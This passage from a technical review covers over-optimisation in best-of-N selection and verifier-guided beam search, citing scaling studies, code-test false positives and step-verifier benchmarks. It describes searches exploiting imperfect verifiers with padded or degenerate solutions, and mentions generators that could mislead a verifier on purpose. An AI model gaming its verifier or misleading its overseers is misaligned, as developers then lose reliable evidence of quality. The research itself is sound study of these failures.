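Gao and colleagues defined d as the square root of the KL divergence. They found that the average gold score, measured from the generator's own average, closely followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy. The curve is a parabola in d that peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β.

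The team chose this formula by trying several on data for up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000 candidates, and the formula predicted the result well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

The table shows how the formula behaves. The last column is an invented case in which the peak happens to fall at 100 candidates.

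| N | KL (nats) | d | Gain as a share of the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 66% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 56% |

The peak is broad. In this case 16 candidates do as well as 1,000, and the gain wouldn't disappear until about 5 million. If the parabola is roughly right, overshooting the best N by a factor of ten mainly wastes computation, but a factor of several hundred loses a large part of the gain.

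The proxy score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d. One reason may be that the highest of N normal draws grows as √(2 log N), which is close to d multiplied by √2 for large N. The previous section described this growth, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses it to analyze more cautious selection rules. A developer who watches only the proxy score would therefore see steady improvement both before and after the peak in true quality.

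### Larger proxies and more training data

Larger proxy reward models led to better gold scores, and β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. For a given α, a smaller β makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger N. Gao and colleagues interpret this trend as a sign that larger reward models are harder to exploit.

More training data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and larger proxies needed about as much data as smaller ones to improve on this. Repeating the same data made almost no difference. Random guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, training four times on them gave 0.684, and training on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

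The gold scores of generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although the larger one gained less from selection because it started from better answers. This suggests that the safe amount of selection depends more on the verifier than on the generator, but two sizes are limited evidence.

KL divergence is useful only for comparing best-of-N systems with each other. When Gao and colleagues trained the generator against the proxy with reinforcement learning, the divergence was much larger for a similar change in quality. A value found to be safe for one method therefore can't be applied to the other.

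### How much selection can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the reward model learned from M comparisons and selection may use a divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The argument starts from a large collection of possible answers whose true qualities are drawn independently from one normal distribution. For each prompt, a fraction p of these answers is relevant. Two separate limits then apply.

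The first limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the system can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of that many normal draws is on average at most about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean. The second limit comes from the selection itself, because a system that stays within divergence K can't gain more than √(2K) standard deviations, however much data it has. The gain can't exceed the lower of the two limits.

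To test the effect of M, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the team used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold score across all the values of N they tried.

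For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Extra data clearly has sharply diminishing returns. The exact formula is less certain, because log M accounted for 99.0% for the same proxy, which is too close to 99.2% to tell the two apart. For the two larger proxies trained on clean labels, √log M did predict the scores significantly better than log M. Randomly reversing a third of the labels made the fits slightly looser but didn't change their general shape.

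Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so datasets with more comparisons also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Part of the benefit credited to more comparisons could therefore come from the wider range of prompts.

### What this implies for setting N

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the divergence K in step with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1, so N should grow roughly in proportion to M. Their proof of what a system can achieve is weaker than their upper limit, with √M in place of M. A developer who collects 100 times as many comparisons could therefore justify between 10 and 100 times as many candidates.

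The theory doesn't give a starting value for N. That value depends on p, which describes how much comparisons for one prompt reveal about another, and nobody has measured p for a real reward model. The gain from following the rule is also modest, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

The theory does not predict a fall either. Its ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected quality given the comparisons, so choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger pool never lowers expected quality, though the gain levels off. When true quality falls with a trained proxy, the cause must be something the ideal case leaves out, such as the systematic errors on unfamiliar answers described in the previous section.

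Developers have to find a good N by testing on problems where they can measure true quality. Gui and colleagues advise stopping at the first N where another candidate no longer helps, provided that the curve has a single peak, and never going beyond the largest pool tested. The parabola is flat near its top, so choosing a slightly smaller N sacrifices little quality. In the table above, stopping at 16 candidates instead of 100 reduces sampling by 84% while losing only 8% of the gain.

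### Curves that kept rising

The best-known counterexample to an early peak is the 2023 experiment by Lightman and colleagues. Their step verifier's lead over both majority vote and the outcome verifier widened up to 1,860 candidates, more than four times the number at which the GSM8K curve turned down. The number of candidates compared therefore can't explain why the two experiments differ.

Model size probably explains some of it. Lightman and colleagues built their step verifier from GPT-4, which is far more capable than the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3. But size can't explain all of it, because their outcome verifier also came from GPT-4, and only that verifier showed the slight decline on the easiest problems mentioned in the first section. The step verifier held steady on the same candidates. Both verifiers had the same base model, generator and candidate pool, so the difference between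 them must come from their training data.

The two verifiers' training sets differed in more than the type of label. The outcome verifier learned from random solutions, while most of the step verifier's training solutions were wrong ones that an earlier version had rated highly. In a smaller comparison, the team removed this difference by training verifiers on identical solutions with three kinds of label. When the verifiers selected from 500 candidates, labels for each step worked best, followed by a single label per solution from the large step verifier, and then labels based on the final answer.

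The gap between the last two suggests that final-answer labels do harm by marking faulty reasoning as correct when it reaches the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues used such labels and acknowledged this problem, so it may have contributed to the decline they measured.

The step verifier's advantage also held on new material. Lightman and colleagues tested the verifiers on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidate answers for each. The step verifier chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome verifier and 61.3% for majority vote. The outcome verifier did worse than majority vote on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, and beat it overall only because of the mathematics competition questions.

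On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems, the average score can also rise while quality falls on the easy ones. More candidates helped most on the hardest problems, where a pool may need to be large before it contains any correct solution, and those gains can outweigh the losses on easy problems.

Newer results suggest that clear falls in true quality are uncommon on mathematics problems, at least up to a few hundred candidates. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and a 500-problem MATH set, then scored them with four reward models. When the reward models could see both the question and the answer, quality had no statistically clear fall in any of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set.

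Accuracy did fall when the researchers hid the question from the reward model. On MATH, accuracy under a reward model called Tulu then peaked at four candidates instead of 64, and by 256 candidates it was six percentage points below the peak. But the unfamiliar input format seems to have done more damage than the missing information. When the researchers kept the user's turn in the input and masked only its content, the peak moved to 96 candidates and the later drop was small enough to be noise. A small mistake in how a developer formats a verifier's input could therefore turn a safe number of candidates into a harmful one.

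Even when accuracy keeps rising, an imperfect verifier slows the later gains. Yano and colleagues show that with a perfect selector, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of answers compared, N, grows, but with a learned verifier whose scores follow normal distributions, it shrinks at best roughly as a power of N.

### Weak tests on code

Unit tests only accept or reject a program, so accuracy on a given task levels off at the ceiling derived in the previous section instead of falling. More attempts can still do harm if returning a wrong program is worse than returning nothing. Stroebl and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to check whether accepted programs were correct.

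One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One program passed the original tests, which used only whole numbers, but failed the larger suite because it converted decimals to whole numbers. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

The team then gave each correct program one point and subtracted points for each wrong program that passed. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though the calculation did not count computation against extra attempts. With a ten-point penalty, the paper's theoretical model implied that almost every generator would score best by making no attempts.

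The cause is the mix of easy and hard tasks discussed in the previous section. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate its effect with a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and the rest as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following chances for each attempt, provided that the tests rejected all earlier ones:

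| Attempt | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% |

If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, the third attempt does more harm than good. Doubling that penalty makes even the second attempt harmful on balance.

The best number of attempts varies widely between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the risk of a false positive rose much more gradually, and the best number was far higher when wrong answers did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. People wrote the tests they used, but a coding agent often has to write its own, and those may reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones. Developers also need to estimate how much harm a bug would do in their own software. A wrong answer may do almost no harm in a throwaway script, but in security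 software the harm may far outweigh the benefit of a correct answer.

### Gold models, human judges and scale

A gold model makes large experiments practical, but it is itself a proxy for human judgement. In the riddle above, the gold model scored the pothole answer higher than the usual answer, a sponge. It rated the answer selected from 30,000 candidates the best in the table, though most people would probably say that quality peaked at ten candidates.

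The curves from Gao and colleagues measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so they leave out any errors the two share. Those errors could be substantial, because the proxies learned from the gold model's labels and all the models came from the GPT-3 family. Gao and colleagues say that correlation between reward models is one reason their results might not transfer to real use. They also point out that human labels can differ from what people actually want, which is another source of over-optimisation that the experiment doesn't capture. Aouad and colleagues used proxies and a gold model from different families, which reduces the overlap, but they also leave human preferences for later work.

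Quality can be measured more reliably in mathematics and code, because final answers and large test suites don't depend on a reward model's judgement, although an answer check still passes a solution that is right by luck. The declines that Cobbe and colleagues and Gui and colleagues measured on mathematics show that over-optimisation isn't just a product of using one reward model to grade another.

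Most of the models in these experiments are small by the standards of 2026. Apart from those built on GPT-4, the verifiers had at most a few billion parameters, and the tasks were short questions rather than projects that would take an agent hours. The trend with proxy size gives some reason to expect that larger verifiers can handle larger pools of answers. However, Gao and colleagues tested that trend only up to 3 billion parameters, and with generators they considered too weak to mislead a verifier on purpose.

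## Does scoring each step during search make errors worse?

The verifiers in the last section mostly scored finished answers. Step-level beam search uses a verifier to score partial answers, which can make the verifier's errors worse because the search can't recover a partial answer it has dropped. The same pruning can also greatly reduce the compute needed to solve hard problems. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends mainly on how well the verifier scores partial answers and how many options the search compares.

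### One round of beam search

Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6. There are 25 multiples of 4, 16 multiples of 6, and 8 multiples of both, so the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. The generator writes four possible first steps, and the search keeps the two with the highest scores. The scores in this example are invented.

| First step | Sound? | Score | Kept? |
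| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the 25 multiples of 4 to the 16 multiples of 6 to get 41 | No | 0.93 | Yes |
| All such numbers are even, so count the 50 even numbers | No | 0.88 | Yes |
| Count the multiples of 4, then the multiples of 6 not yet counted | Yes | 0.86 | No |
| Find the multiples of 12, which belong to both groups | Yes | 0.71 | No |

In the next round, every partial answer continues one of the two mistaken steps. Unless the generator corrects the mistake later, all the finished answers will be wrong. Best-of-N would have completed all four, so 33 would have been among the candidates, though the verifier might still have chosen a wrong answer.

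These losses add up over a long solution. If each round has a 95% chance of keeping at least one sound partial answer, independently of the other rounds, the chance that one remains is 60% after 10 rounds and 36% after 20.

Step-by-step search can still be worthwhile because good pruning saves a lot of work. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the generator gets each one right half the time. A single attempt then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. With a perfect verifier, a system that tries each step four times and continues from a correct one succeeds 52% of the time. Four complete attempts use the same number of steps but contain a correct solution only 0.4% of the time.

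He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) formalize this comparison in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*. They measure the difficulty of each token as 1/p, where p is the probability that the generator writes the right token. Guarantees for methods that choose among complete answers typically involve the product of these difficulties, while the main term in the guarantee for beam search depends on the largest one. Their search scores partial answers by the generator's own probabilities, estimated from samples, and uses a reward model only at the end.

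Pruning can fail even in this setting. He and colleagues construct a case where ordinary beam search loses the correct answer at least half the time unless the number of samples per token grows with the square of 1/p. The cause is a form of the selection effect described earlier. A one-in-a-million token that turns up once in 1,000 samples gets an estimated probability of one in 1,000, and enough of these flukes can displace the right token. Discarding tokens with low estimated probabilities reduces the requirement, so that it grows almost in proportion to 1/p. But the proof assumes that the generator assigns the correct path a higher probability than every wrong one at each stage, which is a strong assumption for a hard problem.

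### Gains at small budgets, losses at large ones

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 MATH questions. Google's PaLM 2-S* generated the solutions, and a step verifier predicted how likely each partial solution was to end in the right answer. Both methods chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the verifier's scores. Beam search was clearly better with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often did worse than best-of-N.

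Snell and colleagues also tried a more careful search that wrote up to three further steps before scoring each option. This should improve the scores if the verifier is accurate. With the same amount of compute, however, it generally did worse than the other methods, probably in part because the extra steps used up the compute budget. The team mainly blames exploitation of the verifier. Some searches produced solutions padded with repetitive steps that added no information, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps.

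The results also depended on question difficulty, which the team measured by how often the generator solved each question unaided. On the easiest two-fifths of questions, beam search got worse as its budget grew, but best-of-N did not. On the next two-fifths, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. Neither method made much progress on the hardest fifth. Snell and colleagues suggest that the verifier is already mostly right on easy questions, so further search mainly amplifies its remaining errors. On harder questions, the generator rarely finds a correct solution alone and benefits from guidance.

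With only 16 solutions, choosing the method by question difficulty nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-64. The 16 solutions don't include the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty.

### When search covers fewer problems than sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, asked whether beam search finds any correct solution. They fine-tuned two small open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, as generators for GSM8K and MATH. They also trained two kinds of verifier. An outcome value model learned from final answers to estimate the chance that a partial solution would succeed, and a step verifier learned from Math-Shepherd, an open dataset of automatically labeled steps.

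The search generated eight possible next steps for each partial solution it kept. Yu and colleagues compared its coverage with that of plain repeated sampling at the same number of complete solutions. This comparison gives search an advantage, because it generated roughly eight times as many steps.

Search beat sampling when only one complete solution was generated. On GSM8K, search guided by the step verifier led by more than 20 percentage points at that stage, but sampling had overtaken it by the time 16 solutions were generated and was about five points ahead at 32. On MATH, sampling overtook the search guided by the outcome value model at four solutions. At 32, sampling led that search by about 20 points and the search guided by the step verifier by nearly 30.

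The table shows search's coverage minus sampling's coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath. MATH has five difficulty levels. For the "unfamiliar" rows, the team left that level out of the training data for both the generator and the verifier.

| MATH problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
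| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With the outcome value model, the loss at 32 solutions grows steadily with difficulty and is larger on unfamiliar problems. The step verifier's loss follows much the same trend but is slightly smaller at level 5 than at level 4. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy and missing labels in Math-Shepherd weakened the step verifier.

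The apparent conflict between these figures and Snell and colleagues' finding that beam search helped most on fairly hard questions may come from what each paper measured. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, while Snell and colleagues scored the one answer that the system returned. On a hard problem, only one of 32 independent attempts may be correct. That problem counts fully towards coverage, but a verifier may well fail to pick the correct attempt. Beam search could find no correct solution to more of these problems and still return more correct answers overall, if it produces many correct solutions to the problems it does solve. The losses in the table therefore matter most when something reliable, such as a proof checker, makes the final choice. Otherwise, they lower the maximum possible accuracy, which the system may not have been close to reaching.

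### Where the search loses the correct answer

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined runs that used the outcome value model to choose which eight of 64 partial solutions to keep in each round. They completed each partial solution several times (four on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to the generator if some round contained no valid partial solution, and to selection if valid ones were available but the search kept none.

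Selection caused between 77% and 89% of the failures, depending on the generator and the problem set. The exact share is uncertain because a flawed partial solution can reach the right answer by luck and still count as "valid". Still, the generator usually produced a partial solution the search could have used. Failures were more common in rounds where only a small fraction of the partial solutions were valid.

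Generating more options didn't solve this. Raising the number of first steps to as many as 256 gave more problems a valid option, but the verifier's success at keeping one barely improved, levelled off or fell.

Step verifiers are particularly weak at scoring early steps. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured how well a 7-billion-parameter step verifier's scores predicted whether a solution would end correctly. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of the solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search has to make irreversible choices using the early scores, while best-of-N can use the more reliable late ones.

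Across 23 sets of mathematics problems, the beam searches averaged just under 72% accuracy, and best-of-N with eight candidates averaged 72.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the searches generated substantially more text. At least one of eight ordinary candidates was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the generator had often produced a correct solution that the verifier failed to rank first.

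Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to correctness. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, scored ten correct solutions to each of many problems and found that the scores differed widely, especially on harder problems. They reduced this noise by changing how they trained the verifier and averaging the scores of several verifiers. Beam search accuracy rose modestly, from 82.8% to 84.6% on GSM8K and from 37.8% to 38.6% on MATH.

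### How wide should the search be?

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for the largest useful number of options in one round. They assume that exactly one option is correct, that its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and that the verifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every score.

The highest of the n − 1 wrong scores is then, on average, about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) above the wrong options' true quality. The correct option gets no such boost, because there is only one of it. The boost equals the quality gap Δ when

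n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

In their experiments, a search of width k keeps k partial answers and generates k continuations of each, which makes k² options per round. The predicted maximum width is therefore the square root of n, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Maximum options, n | Maximum width, k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

The limit rises very quickly as the verifier improves, so a moderately better verifier can support a much wider search. But the exact values depend heavily on the assumption that only one option is correct. Under that assumption, going from 16 options to 64 cuts the correct share by three-quarters, which causes some of the predicted harm. A generator that kept producing correct steps at the same rate would supply about four among 64.

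At Δ/σ = 2.33, a single correct candidate among 16 scores highest about 70% of the time. A single correct candidate among 64 scores highest about 50% of the time, but if four of the 64 are correct, one of them scores highest about 90% of the time. This agrees with the earlier result that a larger pool does no harm when the noise is normal with equal spread and the share of correct candidates stays the same.

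The 70% figure also shows that selection is still useful at n, since a random choice among the 16 options would be right only 6% of the time. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is conservative. More than one option may be correct, and the search keeps k options, so a correct one can survive without ranking first.

The team tested the idea on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One scoring method used perplexity, which is low when the generator assigns a text high probability. The other used a step verifier trained on Math-Shepherd. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

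| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Step verifier, width 1 | Step verifier, width 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Perplexity scoring did not improve Qwen's score and lowered the other two models' scores by 5.4 and 3.9 points. The step verifier raised scores by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The losses are uncertain because the standard errors, which include variation between subjects, reached 3.4 points at width 4.

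In one biology question, the search rejected the correct path because a wrong one scored 0.009 higher. In 44% of the biology selections with perplexity scores, the top two options were less than 0.1 apart.

The experiment shows that the scoring method matters, but it doesn't really test the formula. Dalal and colleagues didn't measure Δ or σ, and they stopped at width 4 because one subject with one random seed already took about a week on a single GPU. Accuracy with the step verifier was highest at the largest width they tried, so they didn't observe the predicted decline with that verifier.

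### The same search with a better verifier

In a later experiment with larger budgets, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026, *From Correctness to Utility*) ran beam search with budgets of 4, 8, 20 and 100, swapping only the verifier. With Llama 3.1 8B on 500 MATH problems, accuracy with an ordinary step verifier fell from 43.2% at the smallest budget to 23.0% at the largest. These figures are for the returned answer, so the fall can't be an artefact of measuring coverage.

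By contrast, their own verifier raised accuracy from 57.4% to 73.6%. It estimates what they call prefix gain, which is how much more often a group of small models solves the problem when given the partial solution than when starting from scratch. A correct step can have no gain, for instance if it restates the question.

The two verifiers were trained on different labels and different solutions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of predicting gain. A third verifier was trained on the same partial solutions as the gain verifier, but it predicted a more conventional estimate of future success. Search guided by this verifier improved from 42.8% to 53.0%. All three verifiers guided the same generator, so a large budget isn't necessarily harmful, but it can be very harmful with the wrong verifier.

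*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* supports the same conclusion. With 12 continuations for each partial answer, its verifier beat one trained only on final answers by 4.9 points on both test sets. A verifier trained on automatically guessed step labels did much worse than either.

There is less evidence outside mathematics, but some of it is encouraging. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model used a written list of criteria to score partial answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100. Results improved with larger budgets in every setting, although the largest budget was only 20 continuations per round. Beam search usually beat answering directly, but Llama 3.1 8B did worse with beam search on one set of science questions.

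### Letting the search go back

If irreversible pruning is part of the problem, one remedy is to let the search undo its choices. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that undoes choices at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. Its aim differs slightly from that of beam search, because it tries to draw answers in proportion to the generator's probability multiplied by the answer's true score, so that good answers are common and the output stays varied.

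Small verifier errors can grow when a system can't go back and change earlier choices. Suppose the task is to write random strings of *a*'s and *b*'s, with both letters equally likely, and the verifier overrates every string that ends in *a* by 10%. A system that samples each letter in proportion to the scores will choose *a* 52.4% of the time. In 100 letters, the bias is hard to notice. In 10,000 letters, the expected number of *a*'s is 5,238, almost five standard deviations above the correct 5,000, so the output almost never looks like a fair sample.

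The backtracking method treats generation as a walk on a tree of partial answers. At each point, the walk can move forward to a continuation or back to the previous step. The weight for each continuation is the generator's probability for it times its score, and the weight for going back is the current partial answer's score. If the current score is 0.8 but the continuations average only 0.2, the walk goes back 80% of the time. If the continuations also average 0.8, it goes back half the time.

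The walk therefore visits an overrated partial answer more often, but it also leaves that answer more often once its continuations score poorly. Over a long walk these effects cancel exactly, so how often the walk visits each complete answer depends only on the generator's probability for that answer and its final score. Errors in the intermediate scores affect only how long the walk takes to reach these frequencies.

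Backtracking also helps when the verifier detects a mistake one step late. Its score can't help choose the current step, but it can prompt the search to go back and undo the previous one.

The strongest guarantee requires every intermediate score to be within a fixed factor of the truth and the final score to be exact. A test suite or proof checker might provide an exact final score, but a learned verifier still makes errors on complete answers. Without an exact final score, Rohatgi and colleagues prove only that the method rarely makes a good answer much less likely than it should be. The number of moves grows with at least the square of the answer's length, and in their experiments the method generally needed more computation than simpler ones.

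Those experiments covered balanced brackets, short Python test cases and sentences without the letter e. The method usually matched the intended distribution better than forward-only sampling did, though it was slightly worse on one measure for the Python task. The team didn't test it on long mathematical reasoning, where beam search has failed most clearly.

### Choosing steps at random

A simpler remedy is to keep moving forwards but draw the surviving partial solutions at random, giving higher scores more weight. Yu and colleagues tried this. In their most random setting, a score of 1 got only about 11% more weight than a score of 0, yet the search kept a valid partial solution more often than with strict ranking, by 6 percentage points on MATH and 11 on the unfamiliar problems. Either the scores had little value in those rounds or the top-scored options tended to share the same mistake.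 The team didn't report whether the final answers improved.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, turned the idea into a complete method and tested the final answers. It builds each solution as follows:

1. The generator proposes one next step.
2. A step verifier estimates the probability V that the step is correct, and a second model estimates the probability Q that the solution will end correctly from there.
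3. The system accepts the step with probability (V × Q)^α, where α sets how strongly it relies on the two models.
4. After a rejection the generator proposes another step. If the system rejects five in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher acceptance probabilities.

The system builds five solutions independently, so a solution with an overrated step can't displace the others. It then takes a majority vote.

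The second estimate, Q, addresses a failure that resembles the padded solutions Snell and colleagues saw. One problem defined a sequence in which each term is twice the previous one plus one, and asked a question about prime numbers. Beam search guided by V alone kept writing out terms, up to the 21st. Every step was correct and scored about 1.000, but none brought the solution closer. The steps of a successful proof scored between 0.90 and 0.99, and their product was about 0.79, so the ranking favoured the list of terms over the proof.

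The main test used a Qwen generator with 1.5 billion parameters and a verifier with 7 billion. Some of the accuracies are shown below, in percent. The average also includes a set of common-sense questions and a set of logic puzzles.

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | Average of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sample | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 47.9 |
| Majority vote, 25 solutions | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 56.2 |
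| Verifier-weighted vote, 25 solutions | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 59.4 |
| Beam search using V | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 46.0 |
| Beam search using V, then majority vote | 78.4 | 41.1 | 62.1 | 57.0 |
| Beam search using Q, then majority vote | 79.0 | 43.8 | 66.6 | 60.7 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, α = 10 | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 | 63.1 |

On ScienceQA, beam search using V was 11 points worse than a single unguided sample. Taking a majority vote among the finished beams, instead of returning the top-scored one, more than recovered that loss. Much of the loss therefore came from the final choice, after the search had already found correct solutions.

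Random acceptance also helped. With V as the only signal, the new method averaged 61.8%, compared with 57.0% for beam search followed by a vote. Adding Q raised the average only to 63.1%, so how the system used the scores mattered more here than adding the extra model.

Fadeeva and colleagues also varied the budget, raising the number of solutions and the number of options per step together from one to eight. Beam search using V began to decline at about five on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and at about three on ScienceQA. It did not decline on MATH, whose problems were used to train the verifier. The new method stayed among the best at nearly every budget. The declines fit the pattern Yu and colleagues found on unfamiliar problems, but each curve comes from only 100 questions, so the turning points are approximate.

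Random acceptance can't correct for a verifier that consistently scores wrong reasoning higher. One ScienceQA question asks whether the word "pink" would appear on a dictionary page that runs from "parrot" to "property". It would, because "pink" falls between those words alphabetically. The verifier gave higher scores to solutions based on the claim that pink has nothing to do with parrots or property. An ordinary majority vote returned the right answer, but the verifier-weighted vote and Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency both returned the wrong one.

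## Why do step verifiers accept wrong reasoning that looks right?

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give an example of a false step that reads as well as the true ones around it. The problem asks for the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model wrote this solution, shortened here:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°, so adding or subtracting 360° doesn't change it.
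2. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°, which gives n = 28.

Step 3 begins with a true statement, that the graph of cosine is symmetric about 180°, but its formula lacks a minus sign, because cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The symmetry means that cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives the correct answer of 152.

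To catch the error, a verifier has to check whether the formula follows from the sentence before it. There is no other sign of the error, because the terms and the subtraction are right and the next step uses the result correctly. Testing one value is enough to reveal it, since cos 30° is about 0.87 and cos 150° is about −0.87. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, found the mistake with this test.

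### What ProcessBench and PRMBench measure

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems from GSM8K, MATH and the olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none. They did not judge later steps, because a step that reasons correctly from a wrong value is hard to call right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators agreed, out of at most five. This removed about 30% of the solutions, probably including some of the hardest to judge.

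A verifier's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often it finds the earliest error in a flawed solution, and how often it accepts every step of a sound one. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower accuracy. A verifier that accepts everything scores 0 because it never finds an error, and one with accuracies of 90% and 30% scores 45, while their simple average is 60.

The table shows some F1 scores from December 2024.

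| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd step verifier, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen step verifier trained on human labels, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to find errors | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted to find errors | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

OpenAI's o1-mini did far better than the step verifiers, although it was not trained specifically for this task. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lead of such models to the reasoning they write before giving a verdict. Step verifiers have since improved. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, a newer 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier averages about 73 on the four sets, compared with 56.5 for the Qwen verifier in the table.

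The annotators also found flawed reasoning in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A best-of-N test that checks only final answers counts all of these flawed solutions as successes.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* with deliberately inserted errors to compare different kinds. They had GPT-4o add a chosen kind of flaw to correct solutions from PRM800K, the collection of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues released. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases in nine categories, with 83,456 labeled steps. Some categories cover contradictions between steps, missing conditions, or rules used outside the field where they hold. Another contains only correct alternative solutions, which a verifier should accept. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved over 92% of the changes, so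 some labels are probably wrong.

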